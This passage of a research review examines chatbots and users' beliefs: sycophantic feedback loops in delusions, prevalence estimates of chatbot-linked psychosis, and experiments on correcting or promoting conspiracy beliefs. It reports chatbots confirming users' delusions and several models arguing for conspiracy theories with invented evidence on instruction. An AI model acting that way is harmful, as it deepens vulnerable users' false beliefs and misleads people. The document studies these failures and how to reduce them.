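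$$U_t = 0.374\,C_{t-1} + a\,U_{t-1} + \dots \qquad C_t = 0.450\,U_{t-1} + b\,C_{t-1} + \dots$$

Here *U* and *C* are the paranoia ratings of the user and the chatbot, *t* counts the messages, and *a* and *b* are the shares of each side's own earlier level that carry over. The dots stand for the other factors the team controlled for. Both links between the user's and the chatbot's ratings were positive and statistically significant.

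Two positive links don't guarantee a spiral. An increase in paranoia that passes from the user to the chatbot and back returns at only 17% of its original size (0.450 × 0.374). If we treat the equations as the rules of the conversation and assume that *a* and *b* are equal, paranoia keeps growing only when each side carries over more than about 59% of its earlier level, and below that an increase fades.

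The simulation also involved no people. The same model played both sides of the conversation and rated the results. The researchers had told it to act paranoid, and a model that continues a story tends to stay in character. The conversations lasted ten turns and didn't include effects such as losing sleep or friends. Dohnány and colleagues accept that the results can't establish how people think. The results do show that this model adapts to a paranoid conversation, which is the chatbot's part of the feedback loop.

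Tests of real chatbots provide some support for the chatbot half of the loop. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* found high rates of inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies in all three versions of ChatGPT it tested, although GPT-5 did better than the free version. The human half still needs to be tested in an experiment or a long study of real users.

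### How often it happens

Case collections such as the Human Line Project's can show what severe cases look like, but not how common they are, because nobody knows how many users the cases came from. By contrast, AI developers can search all their users' conversations, and hospitals can search their patients' records.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, instead looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality. In the largest clinical series, Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

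| Source | Rate | Unit | What it covers | Method of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 0.07% | Users active in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Automated system |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 0.01% | Messages | The same signs | Automated system |
| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 | 0.076% | Conversations | Replies that confirm delusions or invent information | Claude models |
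| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 | 0.048% | Conversations | Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | Claude models |
| Bergson and colleagues, December 2022 to April 2026 | 0.013% | Mental health patients | Psychosis linked with chatbot use | Keyword search, then three human raters |

The rates measure different things, though they look alike. OpenAI's 0.07% measures the state of users, whatever caused it, and people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder use chatbots too. With 800 million weekly users, that rate would mean about 560,000 people a week, but it would be wrong to conclude that ChatGPT made them all ill.

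OpenAI also warns that many of the flagged cases could be false alarms. Suppose 200 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that catches 180 of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else would flag about 680 people, or about 0.07%. Only about a quarter of those flagged would be real cases. The system could also miss people who express a delusion calmly.

Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week. Their "severe" category is much broader than delusion because it includes any reply with fabricated information. The 0.048% of conversations with adopted beliefs are not a subset of the 0.076% rated severe, since the team also looked for adopted beliefs in conversations rated moderate. The 0.048% may be an underestimate because people who act on a false belief often don't return to tell the chatbot. The model's severity ratings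 were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart.

The summaries of these conversations describe a pattern much like the feedback loop. In one group, users went from an initial suspicion to elaborate stories of organised stalking over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. They kept asking things like "am I crazy?" and took each confirmation as proof. The AI distorted users' beliefs more often by validating what they already thought than by inventing facts.

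A rate per conversation can also differ greatly from a rate per person. Suppose one user in 10,000 is delusional and has 250 conversations, like the average person in the study by Moore and colleagues, while everyone else has ten. The delusional user would account for 0.01% of users but 0.25% of conversations.

The clinical rate has the opposite weakness, because it depends on what doctors happened to write down. Its denominator includes patients who never used a chatbot, and doctors who don't ask about chatbot use won't record it. In a similar Danish search of 53,974 psychiatric patients' records, Olsen and colleagues found 38 patients whose notes were compatible with harm from chatbots. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of them, or 0.02% of all the patients. Aarhus University's *New research* describes the harmful cases as "only the tip of the iceberg". The notes also described 32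 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed good for their mental health, such as for company.

The evidence indicates that such delusions are rare among users, but it doesn't show how often chatbots cause them. The developers' figures are also about a year old, and both the models and their users have changed since then.

### Cause, trigger or theme

Torous and two co-authors sort cases by the chatbot's role. As a catalyst, it sets off psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them. As an amplifier, it worsens existing symptoms. As a co-author, it helps develop a story that encourages the person to take risks. As an object, it is what the delusion is about, as when someone believes a chatbot has supernatural powers.

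The Vanderbilt raters applied these categories to the 28 patients they judged to have psychosis linked with chatbot use, and classed 18 as amplifier cases and only three as catalyst cases (Lee, 2026, *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*). Yet 17 of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, so in at least 14 of those episodes the raters did not think the chatbot had started the symptoms. Psychosis often develops gradually, and early symptoms can appear long before a first diagnosis. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, suggests that people at this stage turn to chatbots because they are "hungry for answers" about their confusing experiences.

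First episodes were less common among patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use (29%). This difference fits Sheffield's explanation, but we would also expect it if chatbots were causing new illness, because a new illness begins with a first episode. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an early version of the study, includes 17 more patients with neutral chatbot use. Lee reports that three of them (17.6%) were having a first episode, so the comparison involves few patients.

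The timing of the cases is just as hard to interpret. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. The rate rose from about one case every four months to about one a month. But by then many more people were using chatbots, and doctors had begun to hear about the problem.

Historical cases support the view that AI merely supplies the theme of a delusion. In 1810 a doctor published an account of a man who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him, and later patients believed they were receiving messages from radios and televisions. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* places chatbots in this tradition. But a television does not really talk to its viewer, as Torous points out, while a chatbot answers and may agree with what the user believes.

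Nielsen and Osler doubt that chatbots often create psychosis, because chatbots have so many users that we would expect far more cases if they did. This is a good argument against a common effect but a weak one against a rare effect. If chatbots caused psychosis in one user in 100,000 each year, a billion users would produce 10,000 cases. A clinic serving 500,000 of those users would see five a year, too few to produce the wave of patients that Torous expected but never saw.

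Different cases may well have different causes. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man whose mania followed drug use, and consider the chatbot one factor among several. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. His evening chatbot use increased during treatment, so the chatbot can't have started his illness, though it may have hindered his recovery. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, likewise propose that a user's vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and errors.

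The three views nevertheless make different predictions.

| View | New cases of psychosis | Who falls ill | After the person stops using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI creates delusions | Rise as use spreads | Some people with no raised risk | Delusions tend to fade |
| AI brings them out in vulnerable people | Rise, or occur earlier in life | Mainly people with early symptoms or a family history | Symptoms ease, but the risk remains |
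| AI supplies the theme | Stay the same | People who would have fallen ill anyway | The illness continues, perhaps with another theme |

One patient's recovery after he stops using a chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot caused his delusion. The man with the stock market delusion also received treatment, and episodes of mania often end anyway. Nielsen and Osler note that many cases reported in the media resemble a form of psychosis that begins suddenly and clears up within weeks.

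Researchers could use national health registers to test whether AI causes additional cases of psychosis or only supplies the theme of delusions that would have developed anyway. They could compare new cases in regions or age groups where chatbot use spread at different speeds. If 30 people in 100,000 develop psychosis each year, a 10% rise adds only three cases per 100,000, which chance could easily produce in a single city. Researchers would therefore need data on millions of people, and would have to account for other changes, such as in drug use.

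If cases did rise, a cohort study could help show whether chatbots affect only vulnerable people. Researchers would recruit people with and without early symptoms or a family history of psychosis, and record their sleep, symptoms and chatbot use every week. Dated chat logs would show whether heavy use came before or after the first odd belief. The group at ordinary risk would have to be very large, because so few of them develop psychosis.

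People may use chatbots more because they are becoming ill, and only random assignment can rule this out. Østergaard has called for experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees, according to PsyPost. Giving a more sycophantic chatbot to people at risk of psychosis would be unethical, but researchers could offer a less agreeable one to a random half of a group of heavy users. If that half's symptoms eased more than the other half's, the chatbot's agreement must have been sustaining the symptoms, though it might not have started them.

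### Is everyday drift a milder form of the same thing?

Dohnány and colleagues expect the feedback loop to affect the wider population more subtly. People without mental illness also favour evidence that fits their beliefs, and chatbots adapt to what they write too. Sharma and colleagues' scale runs from a chatbot that leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected to one that confirms a user's belief in a government plot. This range suggests a continuum, but the researchers built the scale themselves, so it isn't evidence that people move along it.

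Nielsen and Osler consider psychosis a different kind of state from a strongly held false belief. They distinguish "epistemic drift", in which a person's beliefs move away from accepted knowledge, from "existential drift", in which the person's whole sense of what is real becomes private while the chatbot's replies make it feel shared. A gardener who is too sure that vinegar kills weeds still shares her neighbours' sense of what is real, and they can settle the argument by checking whether the weeds died. But someone who sees the weeds as messages may take any result as another message.

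Chatbots may also influence ordinary users and people in the severe cases in different ways. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people's views shifted more when they saw a chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious mattered less. Ordinary users may therefore be trusting the chatbot as an apparent expert, whereas many of the people in the severe cases had bonded with it as a companion. All 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study expressed affection or friendship for the chatbot.

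There is little experimental evidence that mild effects build up by themselves. Participants in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues did not grow more certain over time, though they were not pursuing a single idea. The same process could still produce both overconfidence and delusion if it has a threshold, as in the model by Ghosh and colleagues, and lack of sleep, isolation or an emerging illness could push someone across it.

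Researchers could test this by following many heavy users who pursue a single idea for months and regularly showing them good evidence against it. If delusion is an extreme form of ordinary drift, the people who later become delusional should first respond less and less to that evidence. If it is a separate process, changes in sleep, mood or perception should come first, even in people whose beliefs had hardly drifted.

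## What has been shown to protect or improve users' beliefs

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why a method they had published two years earlier works so well. In their original experiments, a chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, and the change was still there two months later. Corrections of such theories usually have modest effects. Many researchers had assumed that a brief conversation could not change believers' minds for long, because believers seemed to care more about group loyalty or their distrust of officials than about evidence.

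### Which ingredient did the work

In the new experiments, people described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained why. An AI model restated the theory in one sentence, which they rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis covered only people who rated it 50 or higher. They then talked to a chatbot that answered their reasons with evidence and arguments, and rated the sentence again. In the first experiment, which had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4, the researchers changed one feature of this conversation at a time.

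| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. In it, the chatbot still said the theory was false, but then used analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Consistent with this, participants who changed their minds mostly credited the chatbot's facts and logic.

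The evidence is therefore strong that facts matter, but weaker that nothing else does. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so a friendly tone could still add a few points. The instruction to avoid facts also removed sources and reasoned argument, so the experiment can't show which of the three contributed most.

The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and had 903 participants. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points after one about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. A single message tailored to the person's reasons, without a conversation, lowered belief by 11.8 points. A search summary might therefore correct people nearly as well as a chatbot if it addressed their reasons, but it usually lacks information about those reasons.

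People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, though the method also worked on people with little trust in AI. Whether people had heard counterarguments before made no detectable difference.

The average participant in the second experiment still leaned towards the theory afterwards, with a rating of 65.9. Of those who had started above the midpoint, 23.1% ended below it. If we treat the averages as one person's belief, the odds on the theory fell from about 4:1 to about 2:1. That is a large change for a short conversation, but good evidence against a baseless theory should usually do more than halve the odds. The new experiments measured belief only immediately after the conversation, so the claim that the effect lasts depends on the 2024 follow-up.

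### Theories about events in the news

A method that depends on facts should work less well when few facts are known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The two experiments had 472 and 1,042 participants, all of whom held conspiratorial views about the event.

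The corrective conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points more than a conversation on an unrelated topic in the Trump experiment, and by 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. It also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a fixed list of the known facts. Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, so the chatbot relied less on facts and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. When there is little evidence, teaching people to wait for more is arguably better than persuading them of another story. The conversation did not raise trust in the official explanation of the Trump attack, perhaps because no clear one existed yet.

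Evidence is mixed on whether the benefit extended to later events. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had taken part in the corrective conversation had about half the odds of thinking that most people would never learn the truth. But the Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan a few weeks later. They did lower agreement with general conspiracy claims by 3.3 points, though this result was barely statistically significant.

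### The same method in reverse

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. Fact-checking software rated about 91% of the theories false.

An ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief in the theory by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it, so arguing for the truth was not clearly more persuasive on average. The table shows the results when the researchers told different models to argue for the theory.

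| Model and instructions | Change in belief (points) | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. The other three newer models, which the researchers had allowed to invent evidence, followed it. These models are no longer the latest, but the contrast shows that a company can build a capable chatbot that resists such misuse, and that several companies had not done so.

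Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to mislead by roughly two thirds without significantly weakening its corrections. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which it started collecting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it was still 64% as effective as usual, mainly because it selected suggestive facts and left out their context. The truthful but sycophantic chatbot in simulations by Chandra and colleagues misled users in the same way.

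In the first experiment, a second conversation immediately afterward rebutted the false claims and admitted that the chatbot had misled participants. This correction undid the damage, leaving participants 5.8 points less convinced than they had been at the start. But someone whose chatbot has an undisclosed purpose may never get such a correction.

In the same experiment, the share of people who would post in favour of a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after the chatbot argued against it. When the models argued for a theory, that share rose by at most 8.8 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. This is encouraging, but the posts were mock ones, so participants did not risk their reputations by sharing them.

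These results show what someone who controls a chatbot's instructions could do with it, but they don't show how often chatbots promote conspiracy theories unprompted. People who firmly reject a theory might also be harder to persuade than these undecided participants.

### Help that ends with the conversation

A person can stop believing one false claim without getting better at spotting others. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested both outcomes in the United States, India and Singapore, with about 2,200 people in the main analysis. The false claims paired genuine photographs with misleading captions. For example, a picture of a 2020 parade in Ohio appeared with the claim that over 200,000 Amish voters had registered for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024.

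One group received no correction, another received links to sources, and a third read a written fact-check. The fourth talked to a chatbot that gave a verdict after leading them through five steps, including comparing the photo with the caption and checking the source. The table shows differences from the group that received no correction, in standard deviations.

| | Telling true from false | Willingness to share false claims |
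|---|---|---|
| Links | +0.019 | −0.120 |
| Written fact-check | +0.042 | −0.109 |
| Chatbot | +0.097 | −0.122 |

Only the chatbot significantly improved people's judgement of the claims, and the gain was tiny, enough to move someone from the middle of the uncorrected group to about the 54th percentile. All three corrections made people less willing to share false claims, by about the same amount. A list of links would therefore reduce sharing about as well as a long conversation, with much less effort.

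The judgement score may also partly reflect general suspicion. It averages people's accuracy in rating six items, which the paper describes as fake news in one place and as a mix of true and false in another. If most were false, someone who doubted everything would score well. People may also have become less willing to share true claims, but the study measured sharing only for false ones.

A week later, the chatbot's advantage had disappeared. Its users had lost 0.10 points on the five-point scale relative to the uncorrected group, which was not quite significant (p = .090). Jaidka and colleagues think the decline is real and point to larger drops in some analyses for India and Singapore. But those were a few results among many, and the US data showed no consistent decline. The evidence that the benefit did not last is stronger than the evidence that the chatbot did harm.

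In a smaller study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged news items with an AI system's help over a month, and 67 completed the study. Their accuracy was 21 percentage points higher while they had help. They also judged new items without help right after using the AI, and by the fourth week their accuracy on these had dropped by 15.3 points, mainly because they missed more of the fake ones. They may have come to rely on the system to do the checking.

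The 2024 conspiracy results are compatible with this, even though they lasted two months. Those participants learned why one theory was wrong, and could remember the reasons. To judge an unfamiliar claim, they would have needed a method of checking, and watching a chatbot check something seems to teach that poorly. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should demonstrate the method once and then leave more of the steps to the user each time, but they did not test this.

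### Explanations and warnings

An interface could help people notice weak answers by showing where each answer came from and what it leaves out. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowd workers pairs of AI answers to the same question. One answer in each pair was based on relevant documents, while the other either came from the model's memory or covered only one aspect of the topic. The workers chose which answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing an explanation.

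Workers put more trust in the better of two answers in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 of 300 with them. Explanations that linked each statement to a source produced the most switches from the worse answer to the better one (27 in 100 comparisons), followed by those that listed the passages behind an answer (23) and those that pointed out what the answer had missed (19).

Trust shifted towards the better answers instead of rising for all of them, which appears to be an improvement in judgement, but the explanations made the choice rather easy. Weak answers had labels with the words "no traceable origin" or a list of the points they had missed. Every explanation was true, whereas a real system may not detect that its answer is weak. In Li and Aral's experiment, reference links raised trust even when one of them was broken or irrelevant.

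The sample was also small, with only 21 participants, six of whom supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Nobody judged the same pair twice without an explanation, so some of the change could have come from a second look. In their comments, workers often preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or more practical, and many saw no need for sources on matters of opinion.

Warnings instead tell people about the system's faults in general. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared the usual one-line disclaimer with a series of cards that described particular risks and gave examples. Their 500 US participants then read five health conversations with ChatGPT and rated their trust in such tools.

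The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (0.45 standard deviations). Cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about AI risks in general. Adding an explanation of how language models work had no clear effect. People also became less inclined to prefer AI to ordinary search for medical questions, but they still preferred it for emotional companionship.

This was a change in trust, and nobody knows whether judgement also improved, because Zhou and colleagues did not test whether participants could tell good health answers from bad ones. They asked how confident people were in deciding when to rely on AI, and the cards did not raise that confidence. Among people who received only the disclaimer, those who knew least about AI trusted it most, so some of them probably trusted it too much. But a warning does harm if it makes someone ignore correct advice about chest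 pain.

In their comments, many participants concluded that they should verify important information, but they rarely wrote what they would check or how, which suggests that they lacked a specific plan. The cards also took time to read, and users might not tolerate a five-second delay on each one every time they opened a chatbot.

### Habits with evidence behind them, and habits without

People tend to search for what they already believe, often without meaning to. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) showed this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. When people chose a food whose health effects they were unsure about, those who thought it was healthy tended to write search terms about its benefits, and those who thought it was unhealthy tended to write terms about its risks. Only 8% said they were trying to confirm their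 view.

The wording of a search affected what people believed. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs then differed in the direction of the phrase they had searched, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. ChatGPT's answers to such one-sided queries had similar effects, even though they acknowledged the opposing view. In another test, people thought they were seeing results for different phrases about caffeine, but all saw the same results. Their beliefs about caffeine did not differ, which suggests that the effect came from the results rather than the phrase.

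The gardener would therefore do better to ask whether vinegar kills weeds permanently, and what the evidence is on both sides, than to ask about the benefits of vinegar. Wording questions this way has good experimental support, but getting people to do it is harder. Prompting users to correct for narrow searches themselves had limited success, whereas a search engine and a chatbot that returned broader results did help people update their beliefs. Those updates don't necessarily make beliefs more accurate, because a broader search could move the gardener away from a first view that was right.

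Another common suggestion is to present one's own idea as someone else's, preferably in a new conversation, so that the chatbot is less likely to agree just to please the user. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes a way to test this by giving a model the same opinion as either the user's own or a third person's, such as a professor's. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) says researchers have found that models agree more with opinions stated in the first person. Claiming expertise seems to make little difference.

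The suggestion has been tested on models, but these tests don't show that users end up with better beliefs. How the user describes the other person also matters. If the gardener writes that a foolish neighbour swears by vinegar, a sycophantic chatbot may agree that he is foolish. She would learn more by asking once as a believer and once as a doubter, then comparing the facts in the two replies. This advice follows from the simulations of sycophancy and also needs a trial with real users.

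In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), users reported trying to counter sycophancy by asking neutral questions, writing in a colder tone and giving the chatbot standing instructions to challenge them. These reports show what users find satisfying, which may not be what makes answers more accurate.

*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), which covers six models, finds that explicitly telling a model not to be sycophantic can make it more so. By contrast, GPT-5.4-mini gave far more correct answers under pressure when Naveed and Fain told it to put accuracy before agreement. The two studies used different wording and different models, so a user can't assume that any particular standing instruction will work.

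Aral and colleagues propose a "two-click rule" for decisions about health, money, law or civic life, under which users open at least two primary sources behind an AI answer. The advice is plausible and takes only a few minutes to follow, but they present no trial of it. Two pages that repeat the same report would also give a user little more evidence than one.

### Training chatbots to agree less

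Developers could reduce sycophancy by changing what they reward in training. In the model by Shapira and colleagues, rewarding agreement and correction equally would stop approval training from adding sycophancy, but removing existing sycophancy would require rewarding correction more than agreement.

Efforts to reduce sycophancy could easily go too far. A chatbot that contradicts users who are right also damages their beliefs. *SWAYed by False Premises* points out that a chatbot that ignores everything the user writes would score well on a test of sycophancy without being trustworthy or useful. Greater objectivity is also a commercial disadvantage, since people rated the more objective version of GPT-5.4-mini as less satisfying.

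Little progress is visible so far, since the models that Conlon and Schwardmann compared showed no clear trend after 2024. It is also uncertain how much users would gain, because experiments with less sycophantic chatbots have had mixed results. Researchers changed the chatbot's instructions in those experiments, and retraining a model might have different effects.

### Safeguards for people in crisis

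When someone is losing touch with reality, the first aim is to stop the chatbot from confirming the delusion, and the second is to guide the person towards help. The success of corrective conversations does not show that arguing with a delusion would work, because the experiments on them did not recruit patients and clinical delusions by definition persist despite clear contrary evidence.

In 2025, OpenAI set out to strengthen ChatGPT's replies in such conversations. GPT-5 did better than the free version in the JAMA Network evaluation, but still not well. Such tests measure only the chatbot's replies, so researchers would have to follow users to find out whether a safeguard helps them recover.

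A safeguard also has to identify the users who need it. Because psychosis is rare, most of the people a detector flags may not be ill. If the chatbot urged all of them to seek help, it would interrupt people who might be writing a novel or asking about a relative. A gentle question would barely disturb them, but cutting off the conversation or alerting someone else could do real harm.

Checking each conversation separately could miss delusions that develop over hundreds of short conversations, as in the logs that Moore and colleagues examined. A system that tracked a user's beliefs for months might catch these delusions earlier, but it would considerably reduce the user's privacy.

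### Redesigning search answers

Aral and colleagues want every significant claim in an AI search answer to link to the exact passage that supports it. This would mainly make answers faster to check. The gardener who valued two minutes at $1 was right not to spend them checking an answer about vinegar, because her expected loss from not checking was 50 cents. If a link took her straight to the passage and the check took 15 seconds, it would cost her about 12 cents and be worth doing.

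Łajewska and Balog's study had encouraging results for linking each statement to a supporting passage, but people would still have to open the links, and they seldom do now. The links also wouldn't help when a statement is true but omits something important, such as the regrowth of the weeds. Google would have to verify that each passage supports its claim, or the links would make mistakes seem more credible. Some answers lack even ordinary references. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews showed references for only 50% of answers about Covid, compared with 92% of answers on other subjects.

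Their second proposal is to highlight how certain an answer is and mark claims on which reputable sources disagree, since a synthesised answer hides such disagreements. They cite experiments by Spatharioti and colleagues as evidence that these signals reduce overreliance without slowing people down. Li and Aral's colours also lowered trust, but that experiment did not measure whether people got better at judging the answers. Someone would also have to decide which sources are reputable and how much disagreement warrants a mark. If the threshold were too low, a few dissenting pages could make vaccine safety look like an open question.

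Aral and colleagues also propose quotas for source diversity, limited to reliable sources, and a minimum number of visible links on subjects such as public health. Leung and Urminsky's results with broader search tools offer some support for this, since people did take in the wider range of information. However, greater diversity could lower quality. Leung cautions in Biz New Orleans' *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias* that broader results could expose people to more inaccurate content, and Allaham and Diakopoulos found in their audit that most AI-written pages came from sites the engines seldom cite.

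A quota would also need to count independent reports, which is much harder than counting websites. Otherwise it might only add more sites that describe the same vinegar trial.
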